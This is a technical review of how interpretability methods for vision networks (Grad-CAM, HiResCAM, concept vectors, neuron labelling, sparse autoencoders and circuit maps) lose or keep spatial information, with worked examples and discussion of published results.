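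If a network passes on only the mean of each channel, the gradient is the same at every position in that channel's map. The choice of method therefore makes no difference at the last layer of ResNet-50 or of ConvNeXt, even though ConvNeXt normalises after pooling.

The methods can differ when later layers treat positions differently. This happens in networks like AlexNet, which end in fully connected layers, and in the earlier layers of ResNet-50. The table shows two invented cases with one channel, two positions and a linear layer.

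| Activations | Gradients | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| (2, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 1.5) | (2, 0) |

In the first case, the gradients average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank, although one position adds 2 to the score and the other subtracts 1. Someone reading the map might conclude that the channel doesn't matter. In the second case, Grad-CAM highlights the second position most, although that position has no effect on the score.

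With one linear layer, the values of a HiResCAM map add up to the class score minus its constant. The values of a Grad-CAM map add up to the average score the network would give if we shuffled each feature map at random. In the first case, the two possible orders of the activations give scores of 1 and −1, which average to 0. Grad-CAM's total therefore leaves out the part of the score that depends on where the channel is active.

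### How far HiResCAM can be trusted

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows each position's exact contribution if it uses the last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows. They give no such guarantee for earlier layers or for networks with several fully connected layers. In these cases, a later unit might add the activations of two parts and cap the result at 1. If both parts have an activation of 1, a small change in either has no effect, so the gradients are zero and HiResCAM is blank, even though removing both parts would lower the unit's output from 1 to 0.

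The guarantee also applies to positions on the final grid, not to pixels. Each position has a wide receptive field, so the enlarged map may highlight a region that doesn't contain the evidence.

To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, since the two methods' maps would otherwise have been identical. They measured how far each map was from the locations the network had used in photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. The average distance for each class was between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM and always 0 for HiResCAM. HiResCAM's distances had to be 0 because it computes exactly the contributions that served as the correct answer. Grad-CAM's distances show that the two methods differ in trained networks as well as in constructed examples.

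Grad-CAM's maps often looked better to people. Crowd workers compared the two methods' maps for 250 image-class pairs without knowing which method had produced each map. They more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted region to be larger for 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the named object for 18. Grad-CAM's maps for ResNet-34 also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines (31.8 per cent, compared with 29.1 per cent).

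Draelos and Carin argue that neither result makes Grad-CAM more accurate. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map should highlight the tracks. They also take the low overlap of HiResCAM's maps as a sign that their networks partly relied on the background. This is less convincing, because the maps would also have low overlap if a network recognised dogs by their heads alone.

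Draelos and Carin show two chest scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject the network for relying on the wrong parts of the body.

Even an exact heat map doesn't show whether the arrangement of parts matters. On an ordinary picture of a water tower, HiResCAM highlights both the tank and the legs for a unit that responds only when the tank is directly above the legs, and it does the same for a unit that responds to both parts wherever they appear.

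### Concept vectors tied to a place

To find a concept vector for stripes, a researcher records a layer's activations for images with stripes and for random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights form the concept vector. Kim and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 together with the TCAV score, which measures how often a concept supports a class. For each image of the class, they calculate how the class score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of the vector:

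S = Σ_k Σ_p v_k(p) · g_k(p)

Here v_k(p) is the vector's weight for channel k at position p. The TCAV score is the share of images for which S is positive.

The researcher can either flatten the feature maps into one long list, which gives every position its own weights, or average each map into a single number. On ResNet-50's 14 by 14 grid with 1024 channels, a flattened vector has 200,704 weights and an averaged one has 1024.

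Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied flattened vectors and defined two kinds of spatial dependence:

- A layer's representation of a concept is spatially dependent if some function can recover the concept's location from the activations, for every image that contains it.
- A concept vector is spatially dependent with respect to two locations if every image with the concept at the first location matches the vector better than every image with the concept at the second. The measure of the match is the dot product of the vector and the activations.

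Both definitions use absolute position. Neither requires the network to use the location for its classifications.

To test whether concept vectors can depend on location, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a set of synthetic images that each contain four shapes in various colours and textures. They fitted some vectors to images with a concept anywhere and others to images with the concept only on the left or only on the right. They measured the length of each vector's component at each position, called the spatial norm. Vectors fitted to a concept on one side had high norms on that side and norms close to zero in some other regions.

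Concept vectors can also depend on location by accident. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, when the training images were unrestricted, the norms of vectors for stripes were even across locations on average, but individual vectors were uneven. Their patterns varied with the random images used for comparison. The classifier trained to find each vector probably fits chance differences in location, because it has many weights and few training images. Someone who used a single vector could mistake it for a general representation of stripes.

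Nicolson and colleagues also trained a network on classes that depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the TCAV scores were high for stripes and triangles in general and for both concepts on the left. For the same concepts on the right, the scores often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors. A researcher whose striped images all had stripes on the right might therefore conclude that stripes don't matter for a class of striped triangles. Preliminary tests found much smaller differences between left and right in a vision transformer than in a ResNet-50.

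A similar problem appeared in a ResNet-50 that Nicolson and colleagues trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Some photographs have dark borders, which a network might wrongly use as evidence. In earlier layers, the vector for dark borders had most of its weight at the top of the image, so it may have represented a dark top edge instead. Randomly flipping the example images made the linear classifiers more accurate, but the weights remained concentrated at the top in most layers.

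### What averaging a concept vector gains and loses

Averaging each activation map before fitting a concept vector keeps the vector from depending on position. For example, a layer might have one channel, which responds to stripes, and two positions, left and right. If stripes appear only on the left in the example images, the activations are (1, 0) with stripes and (0, 0) without. A vector fitted to these flattened activations puts all its weight on the left position and misses stripes on the right. The channel's mean is 0.5 for stripes on either side, so a vector fitted to the means detects both.

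Averaging over locations can hide a concept that matters only in certain places. For example, if the class score is the left activation minus the right one, the gradients are 1 and −1, which average to zero.

| Concept vector | Change in activations (left, right) | Change in class score |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened, stripes on the left | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Flattened, stripes on the right | (0, 1) | −1 |
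| Flattened, stripes equally on both sides | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Averaged | (1, 1) | 0 |

The averaged vector suggests that the class doesn't depend on stripes, although stripes alone determine the score. A flattened vector fitted to a balanced set of images leads to the same wrong conclusion.

This is the same cancellation that produced the blank Grad-CAM map. An averaged vector has one weight v_k for each channel, so moving along it adds the same amount at every position:

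S = Σ_k v_k Σ_p g_k(p) = N Σ_k v_k · α_k

The α_k are Grad-CAM's averaged gradients. Nicolson and colleagues tested only flattened vectors, so their results don't show how often this cancellation occurs in trained classifiers.

A researcher could avoid both errors by fitting the vector to averaged activations but keeping the gradients separate:

S(p) = Σ_k v_k · g_k(p)

In the example, this gives 1 on the left and −1 on the right. The resulting map shows where the concept raises or lowers the score, even though the vector isn't tied to a place. The method assumes the network uses the same channels for stripes everywhere. If only global average pooling and a linear layer follow, the gradients are the same at every position, so the map adds no information.

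Both kinds of vector come from a linear classifier, so if the layer has only separate channels for tanks and legs, neither can represent "a tank above legs" as a concept that applies wherever the pair appears in the image.

### Labelling channels from maps or from single numbers

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels a channel by comparing where it activates with the pixels that people have marked as belonging to each concept. According to the summary in *CLIP-Dissect*, it enlarges the channel's feature maps to the size of these annotations and keeps only the areas where activation is in the channel's top 0.5 per cent. For each concept, it then divides the number of pixels in both the active areas and the concept by the number in either, counted over all images. The channel counts as a detector for the concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04.

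For example, if the active areas cover 100 pixels, the concept covers 300, and they share 60, the result is 60/340, or about 0.18. The rule works poorly for very common concepts. The active areas cover only about 0.5 per cent of all pixels, so a concept that covers 12.5 per cent or more can't score above 0.04, even if all the active areas lie on it.

*CLIP-Dissect* needs no marked pixels, because it compares one number per image with CLIP's scores for a list of words. This also let it label five layers of ResNet-50 in about four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. But it can confuse features that appear in the same images. If every boat in a dataset is on water, and the mean activations of a boat channel and a water channel rise and fall together, CLIP-Dissect would give both channels the same label. Network Dissection could distinguish them because they are active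 in different places.

CLIP-Dissect's main limitation, according to its paper, is that it doesn't use spatial information. The paper also shows errors in early layers of ResNet-152. The method failed to recognise a channel that responds to white backgrounds, labelled another "zebra" that probably responds to stripes, and labelled a third "underwater" that probably responds to blue. Location would help most with the background channel, because its active areas lie around the object. A channel that responds to stripes would be active on the zebra itself, so location alone wouldn't rule out the label "zebra". Images of other striped things would be needed to tell whether the channel responds to stripes or to zebras.

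The way people rate labels can hide such errors. Two evaluators judged whether CLIP-Dissect's labels fitted the ten images that most activated each channel. For ResNet-50, the average score was highest in the first layer, at 0.815 out of 1. But if the ten images all show zebras, "zebra" fits them well even when the channel detects only stripes. Showing raters where the channel was active would at least help them notice when it responds to the background.

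### Mean or maximum?

By default, *CLIP-Dissect* ranks images for each channel by the mean of their feature maps. A 3 by 3 map with a single 9 and zeros elsewhere ranks below a map of 2s by its mean, but above it by its maximum. In practice, CLIP-Dissect uses only the 100 highest-ranked images to label each channel, so a different ranking can change the label.

The paper used the maximum for the ResNet-152 examples, to match an existing set of human descriptions, so taking the mean didn't cause the "zebra" and "underwater" labels. It reports similar errors for ResNet-50, but doesn't compare the maximum and the mean on the same channels.

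CLIP-Dissect's main accuracy test also can't show whether the choice between mean and maximum matters, because it used ResNet-50's final outputs, and the mean and maximum of a single number are identical. CLIP-Dissect labelled 95 per cent of these outputs correctly when it could choose from the 1000 class names. Accuracy did depend on how activations were compared with CLIP's scores, and was only 15.9 per cent with cosine similarity.

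Whether the mean or the maximum is the better summary probably depends on the question. The classifier itself uses the mean of each of the last feature maps before global average pooling, so the mean suits a study of how channels contribute to class scores. The maximum may be safer for finding out what a channel detects, as the weak responses of the curve channel that Cammarata studied suggest.

In one experiment, *CLIP-Dissect* took the channel that added most to the score of ResNet-50's predicted class for each image, and guessed that class from the channel's label. The guess was right for 10.3 per cent of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels and 3.4 per cent with Network Dissection's. But CLIP-Dissect could choose from 20,000 words, while Network Dissection had a fixed list of concepts that lacks the ImageNet classes, so the result doesn't show that mean activations produce better labels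 than activation maps.

### Recent evaluations of neuron labels

Newer comparisons also don't settle what role location plays. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method in which a language model suggests labels for a channel, an image generator illustrates them, and the channel's average response to the images determines which label is chosen. The paper compared this method with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). INVERT chooses labels by how well a channel's activation separates images with a concept from images without it, and DnD describes crops of strongly activating images.

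The table gives averages over the four ResNets, two trained on ImageNet and two on photographs of places. The first score is the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the channel more than a random photograph does. The second is the correlation between the channel's activation and a separate model's estimate of how well the label fits each photograph.

| Method | Generated pictures | Correlation on photographs |
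|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| DnD | 0.83 | 0.058 |

The evidence against cropping is mixed. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute DnD's low scores on generated pictures to its crops, which can be hard to interpret, and question whether cropping is useful for labelling at all, but DnD has the highest average correlation on photographs. The methods also differ in their language models and vocabularies, so neither column isolates the effect of cropping. The first column may favour LINE, because LINE and the test used the same image generator. When LINE used a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

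For all four ResNets, the labels describe the output of global average pooling, where each channel is already a single number, so the results can't show whether using feature maps would improve the labels. The first score comes from the *CoSy* benchmark (2024), which also reduces each feature map to one number when it tests earlier layers. A method would therefore get no credit for correctly locating a channel's response in the background.

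Human evaluations of complete methods are similarly limited, because they don't show how much the choice of summary contributes to the results. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), for example, used crowd workers to compare five methods for labelling channels and other units in vision networks, and found that Linear Explanations was clearly the best. A direct test of the summary would use one method to label the same middle-layer channels twice, first from means and then from maxima, and measure how well each set of labels predicts the channels' full maps on new images.

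## What do feature dictionaries and circuit maps miss when they ignore location?

A feature dictionary describes a layer's activations as combinations of learned features, and a circuit map shows which channels or features influence one another. Researchers usually train a dictionary on activation vectors from individual grid positions without including their locations, but they can then apply it at every position to see where each feature is active. Circuit maps often give each connection a single number, which doesn't show how the connection depends on position.

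### Training a dictionary on separate position vectors

Many channels respond to several unrelated things, and researchers use dictionaries to separate these meanings. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a position vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

Here b is a constant vector, d_i is the pattern of channel activations that represents feature i, and f_i(x) is the strength of that feature. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero.

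Suppose two channels respond to curves in neighbouring orientations, and a curve halfway between them activates both at 3. A dictionary with one feature per channel needs a total strength of 6 to rebuild the vector (3, 3), while a single feature with the pattern (0.71, 0.71) needs only about 4.2. So if such curves are common, training favours a separate feature for them.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found features of this kind, which fill several gaps between the orientations of the ten curve channels in mixed3b. Gorton also examined a channel that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and one for both. A stronger sparsity penalty weakened the combined feature and strengthened the other two, so the combined feature may be partly a product of the training settings. Gorton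 offers these results as examples, not as a systematic test of the dictionary's features.

Gorton took activation vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet image, shuffled them, and trained the autoencoder on 5 billion vectors, counting repeats. Because of the shuffling, the autoencoder had no information about which vectors had been neighbours. The sampling also favoured positions with strong activations, because activations are weak at most positions, such as those in backgrounds. The dictionary may therefore describe backgrounds less accurately, which could matter for a circuit that compares an object with its surroundings.

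### Training without location, reading with it

The curve features depend on spatial arrangement even though training did not use location, because a position vector in mixed3b already encodes how small pieces of a curve fit together within its receptive field. Training left out only how position vectors relate to one another.

Interpreters can recover those relations by applying the dictionary at each position, which gives every feature a spatial map like that of a channel. They lose location only if they then reduce this map to its mean or maximum.

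Connections between features can keep their spatial layout too. If feature i in one layer has the pattern d_i, and the dictionary of the next layer reads feature j with the weights e_j, the kernel between the two features is

K_ji(u, v) = Σ_k Σ_c e_jk · w_kc(u, v) · d_ic

where w_kc is the kernel with which channel k reads channel c. This leaves out the ReLU, but it gives one weight for each offset (u, v). For example, if a feature combines two channels with weights 0.6 and 0.8, and their kernels from top to bottom are (5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5), the feature's kernel is (3, 0, 4). An interpreter can read such a kernel in the same way as the kernels of the hand-analysed car circuit.

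*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) traced connections between features by changing activations instead. Bozoukov removed the position vector most related to a feature, found the position vector in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the feature most similar to that vector. This method keeps location, but only for one pair of positions at a time.

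In one of Bozoukov's circuits, mixed4b features for animals facing left and right led to a mixed4c feature for animal faces, much as in the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues described. Bozoukov also reports features for animals on the left or right side of the picture. His training data contained about a billion vectors, the ten strongest from each image, without their locations. Features could still represent absolute position because the channels themselves can encode it. But his examples don't rule out that a feature responds to something else that differs between the two sides. Moving the same animal across the frame would test this.

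### A training loss that shuffling doesn't change

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) proves that the usual SAE training loss is the same for a coherent image and a scrambled version of it. The loss sums the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty at each position, so shuffling the vectors across positions, together with their feature strengths, changes the order of the terms but not the total.

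If neighbouring position vectors are similar, the dictionary will still tend to describe them with the same features. But a dictionary whose grass feature covers the whole lawn has the same loss as one that divides the lawn between several features in a patchwork, if their reconstruction error and sparsity are equal. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this contributes to the holes that often appear in a feature's map inside the object it should cover.

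Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the feature strengths at each position into a smooth part s and a local part r. The smooth part should vary little between neighbours, while the local part should account for boundaries and small objects. Training adds a penalty proportional to

Σ_(p,q) w_pq ‖s_p − s_q‖² + κ Σ_p ‖r_p‖² − Σ_(p,q) w_pq ‖r_p − r_q‖²

The sums run over pairs of neighbouring positions (p, q), and w_pq is the weight of each pair. The constant κ is just large enough to keep the penalty on the local part from becoming negative. The table shows the penalties for one feature on a row of four positions, where every w_pq is 1 and κ is about 3.4.

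| Feature strengths | Total strength | Penalty as smooth part | Penalty as local part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.8 |

An ordinary sparsity penalty is the same for both rows. The spatial penalty is lower for the continuous pattern in the smooth part and lower for the scattered pattern in the local part.

When Spatial-SAE fills a hole in a feature map, it may be repairing an error of the dictionary, but it may also be adding a feature that the network doesn't represent there. This can happen because it estimates the smooth part at each position from the neighbours alone. If a white ball lies on a lawn, the smooth part may include grass at the ball's position, and the local part has to correct this.

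### Better features at the cost of fine detail

Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on synthetic activations, where they knew the true features. They ran 300 comparisons for each of four kinds of sparse autoencoder, which differ in how they keep most features at zero. Spatial-SAE recovered the true features better in 96 per cent of the comparisons. The figure was 100 per cent for two kinds, 98.7 per cent for another and 85.7 per cent for the fourth.

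The synthetic data suited Spatial-SAE because it contained smooth regions and small local features, although Mencattini and colleagues deliberately didn't generate it from the exact model behind their spatial penalty. Adding that penalty to Spatial-SAE's two-part design always improved the F1 score for detecting where features were active, by up to 6.9 percentage points.

For three of the four kinds of autoencoder, Spatial-SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately than the ordinary version in every comparison. For the fourth, it was always more accurate, so a spatial penalty doesn't always make reconstruction worse.

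The tests on a real network used the vision transformer DINOv2 and photographs with a label for every region. For each labelled class, Mencattini and colleagues divided the best-matching feature's F1 score by that of a linear classifier trained for the class. With one common type of autoencoder, this ratio rose from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent. They also compared how similar the features were at two positions in the same region and at two positions the same distance apart in different regions. The difference in similarity grew. Blurring across boundaries wouldn't explain this, since it would make both pairs more similar.

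The loss of accuracy was largest for activations that change sharply from one position to the next. The ordinary autoencoder's advantage in explained variance grew from 0.11 for the smoothest activations to 0.37 for the sharpest. Mencattini and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because concepts mostly extend over regions.

A spatially organised circuit may depend on sharp changes in activation between neighbouring positions. Suppose a row of activations (0, 4, 0) becomes (1, 2, 1) after reconstruction, and the next layer's kernel is (−1/2, 1, −1/2). The total activation is still 4, but the kernel's output at the centre falls from 4 to 1. Spatial-SAE could therefore improve the maps of individual features while distorting the input to a unit that compares neighbours. Replacing a convolutional classifier's activations with their reconstructions and measuring the outputs of such units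 would show how often this happens.

### Features that fire away from their cause

Even an accurate feature map can give a false impression of what activated the feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a "Despair" feature that was strongest on a patch of floor. Spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had caused the activation, and the feature responded only when the picture also contained a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch might label the feature "floor".

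Han and colleagues looked for such causes by tracing the feature's activation back through the network and scoring each image patch's contribution. They tested the scores by adding patches to a blank image in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster in this order than when they started with the patches where the feature was strongest. They also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Mismatches between the most active patches and the causes were rare in early layers and most common in layer 22, at about 14 per cent.

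These results come from CLIP's vision transformer, in which attention can carry information across the whole image in one step. In a convolutional network, the cause of an activation must lie within the receptive field, usually in the smaller part that has a strong influence. Karjauv's masking tests suggest that much less evidence reaches background positions in ResNet-50 than in the transformer Swin.

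Smaller displacements are normal in convolutional networks. A unit that detects a tank above legs may be active at the position of the legs, with the tank one position higher, which is 16 pixels on ResNet-50's 14 by 14 grid. Tracing the activation back would show that the tank contributed, but not whether it had to be above the legs. The insertion test doesn't show this either, because it returns each patch to its original place. Inserting the same patches in different places would test whether the arrangement matters.

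### What circuit maps record

In a circuit map, nodes stand for channels or features, and edges stand for the connections between them. A map is useful only if its circuit reproduces some behaviour of the full network, a property called faithfulness. The table compares three automated methods for convolutional classifiers.

| Method | Node | Edge | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* | Channel | Spatial kernel | Correlation between a channel's activations in the circuit and in the full network |
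| *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* | Channel | One score per pair of channels | Effect of disrupting the circuit's connections or removing its channels |
| *Certified Circuits* | Channel | No separate score; keeps all connections between chosen channels | Accuracy on one class after setting all other channels to zero |

None of these methods uses a separate node for each grid position in a channel, so an interpreter can't tell from the nodes whether a wheel mattered at the bottom of a car or somewhere else.

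The method in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) starts from a few example images of a concept and scores connections between layers, using activations to measure relevance and gradients to measure effect. In InceptionV1, it found all four channels of the hand-analysed car circuit, along with other channels that respond to cars. This agreement supports the choice of channels. But the hand analysis also showed that windows excite the car channel from above and wheels from below. No single score for the connection between wheels and cars can represent this spatial arrangement.

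In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) addressed a different weakness of circuits, which can change when researchers replace a few example images. For each class, they took 50 images, randomly deleted each one with a probability of 60 per cent, and selected channels using the rest. They repeated this 1000 times and kept only channels whose selection rate was reliably above 95 per cent. With 99.9 per cent confidence, adding, removing or replacing one image can't change the decision about any of these channels. The guarantee covers only which channels belong to the circuit, so a certified circuit may still not show what role spatial arrangement plays.

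Other maps use concepts as nodes. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) discovers concepts in each layer without human labels and assigns weights to the connections between them. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) objects that these concepts don't match the network's own units, which makes it hard to tell exactly where in the network a concept arises.

### How a real connection can disappear

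*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* compares several ways of scoring a kernel. One of them, ActGrad, starts from the kernel's output map, before the layer adds the outputs of its other kernels. At each position, it multiplies this output by the gradient of the target and takes the absolute value, then averages over the grid. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling.

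They would cancel in this invented example. A layer has two positions, left and right. Channel Y equals twice the activation of a wheel channel, and the class score is 3 plus Y on the left minus Y on the right. The gradient of the score with respect to Y is therefore 1 on the left and −1 on the right.

| Wheels | Output × gradient, left | Output × gradient, right | Sum | ActGrad | Change in score without the connection |
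|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Right only | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both sides | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A circuit map that added the signed values over all positions and images would give the connection from wheels to Y a score of zero and leave it out, even though removing the connection changes the class score by 2 in two of the three images. The same kind of cancellation can make a Grad-CAM heat map blank.

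Absolute values aren't suitable for every purpose. ActGrad gives the connection its highest score when wheels are on both sides, even though removing the whole connection from that image doesn't change the class score. The sum of zero correctly predicts this, but it is misleading as an explanation of how the network arrived at the class score, because removing the connection only on the left would lower that score by 2.

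Another criterion in the paper, SNIP, multiplies each weight in the kernel by its gradient and then takes the absolute value. The gradient of a weight w(o) at offset o already adds up all positions:

∂f/∂w(o) = Σ_p x(p + o) · ∂f/∂A(p)

Here f is the target, x is the input map and A is the output map. Effects at different positions in the image can therefore cancel before SNIP takes the absolute value. In the example, SNIP gives 2, 2 and 0 for the three images, which matches the size of the change in the last column. Opposite weights within a larger kernel don't cancel, because SNIP scores each weight separately.

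The paper tested these criteria on 60 randomly chosen channels in each of several networks, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet-18. ActGrad and SNIP performed about equally well, though ActGrad was slightly better in some cases. Cancellation within an image therefore seems to have had little effect on the typical circuit. But the comparison used medians, which could hide large errors in a minority of channels.

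The choice of target can also hide a connection. In this comparison, the target was the sum of the absolute activations over a channel's whole map. Suppose a channel's activation at each position is 3, plus the activation of Y one position to the left, minus the activation of Y one position to the right. If Y is 2 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, the channel's map around that position changes from (3, 3, 3) to (1, 3, 5). The sum is 9 in both cases, so the gradient of the sum with respect to Y is zero. ActGrad would then give a score of zero to every kernel that feeds into Y, even though Y changes the map.

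Exact cancellation of this kind is probably uncommon because it requires all the activations to have the same sign. For circuits on particular images, the paper used the highest activation in each map as the target, which avoids the problem. An interpreter who suspects a missing connection can do the same and compare the results.

### Circuits with the same channels and different operations

A circuit map that leaves out location can identify which channels a class depends on, because a channel can be removed from the whole grid without knowing where it was active. But the map doesn't determine how the channels work together. For example, one unit might respond to a tank directly above legs, and another to a tank and legs anywhere in the image. The table gives invented outputs for these two units on a picture of a water tower.

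| Change | Tank above legs | Both parts anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Tank channel set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Legs channel set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Metal channel set to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Tank and legs exchanged | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows support the same map for both units, with connections from tanks and legs but not from metal. For both units, this map correctly predicts the result of every channel removal. Only exchanging the parts shows that the units perform different operations.

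Ignoring location also limits comparisons between circuits. Anani and colleagues divide the number of channels that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. This overlap averaged 0.973 when they repeated their procedure with different random deletions, so the procedure selects channels very consistently. But if two networks each contained one of the units in the table, and researchers matched their channels correctly, the two circuits would have an overlap of 1.

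If two circuits in the same network contain the same channels and keep all connections, the weights between those channels are also the same. Different images may still use different parts of those weights. For example, a kernel could have a positive weight at the top that helps with one class and another at the bottom that helps with a different class. Both classes would then depend on the same channels and kernel, but on different spatial arrangements.

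Comparing kernels instead of channels gives more detail. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* examines an AlexNet channel that responds both to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The circuits for the two kinds of image shared most of their kernels in the first layer but diverged in later layers. As a control, the researchers split the combined images at random and found a circuit for each half. These circuits overlapped strongly in every layer, so the divergence came from the content of the images, not the search procedure.

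Keeping kernels in a circuit helps only if the interpreter looks at how their weights are arranged in space. In the paper's diagrams, the colour of each connection shows only the average sign of the kernel's weights, so positive and negative weights can cancel, as they do in a table of sums.

### Are channel-level maps good enough in practice?

Channel-level maps need less computation than maps that also track position, and their defenders can point to their success in predicting what happens when researchers remove channels. Anani and colleagues selected from 3840 channels in ResNet-101. Treating each channel at each position as a separate node would give about 1.5 million nodes for images 224 pixels wide. Finding one circuit took about 1.0 second without their guarantee and 2.4 seconds with it, on a single graphics card.

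Their accuracy figures also look impressive at first. The table gives the share of images that received the expected label, averaged over classes. Ordinary circuits come from the same selection method but without the guarantee. The last column gives the share of channels in the certified circuits.

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits | Channels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
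| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 34% |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 42% |

The ImageNet result may be too optimistic because it uses the same images to find and test the circuits. The other two rows use new images, but they share a more serious problem because the test runs each circuit only on images assigned to its own class. If a researcher removed every channel that supports any class other than "water tower", the network might label every image "water tower" and score 100 per cent on water towers without recognising anything.

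The ImageNet-O results suggest that something like this happens. The dataset's pictures show objects that belong to none of ImageNet's 1000 classes, so no class label can be right, yet the certified circuits gave the expected label to 98 per cent of them. Their accuracy on ImageNet-A is also suspiciously high. In Karjauv's test of a ResNet-50, the right class ranked first at one or more positions in only 38.9 per cent of those photographs. The networks differ, but it seems unlikely that the circuits found hidden evidence for the right class in nearly all the photographs.

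Running each circuit on images of other classes and counting its false positives would show whether it recognises its class or tends to predict that class whatever the image. Without this test, the figures show only that the selected channels are enough to produce the class label, not how the network recognises the class.

The test for kernel-level circuits is more demanding, because they have to reproduce how a channel's activation varies across 2000 images from all 1000 classes. A circuit that always gave the same output would fail. But the test uses the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit that halved every activation, or even reversed its sign, would still get a perfect score.

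In a version of AlexNet trained to have few strong weights, circuits with half of the relevant kernels reached correlations above 0.99 for all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers. With a fifth of the kernels or fewer, the correlations varied widely between channels. Some channels therefore have circuits small enough to inspect by hand, while others depend on many kernels.

The computation required is a good reason not to make every channel at every position a separate node, but a weaker reason to leave out kernels. Backpropagation gives the gradients for all kernels in a single pass through the network, and the kernel-level experiments also ran on one graphics card. In a circuit as small as the 13-kernel one in AlexNet, a researcher can inspect every weight.
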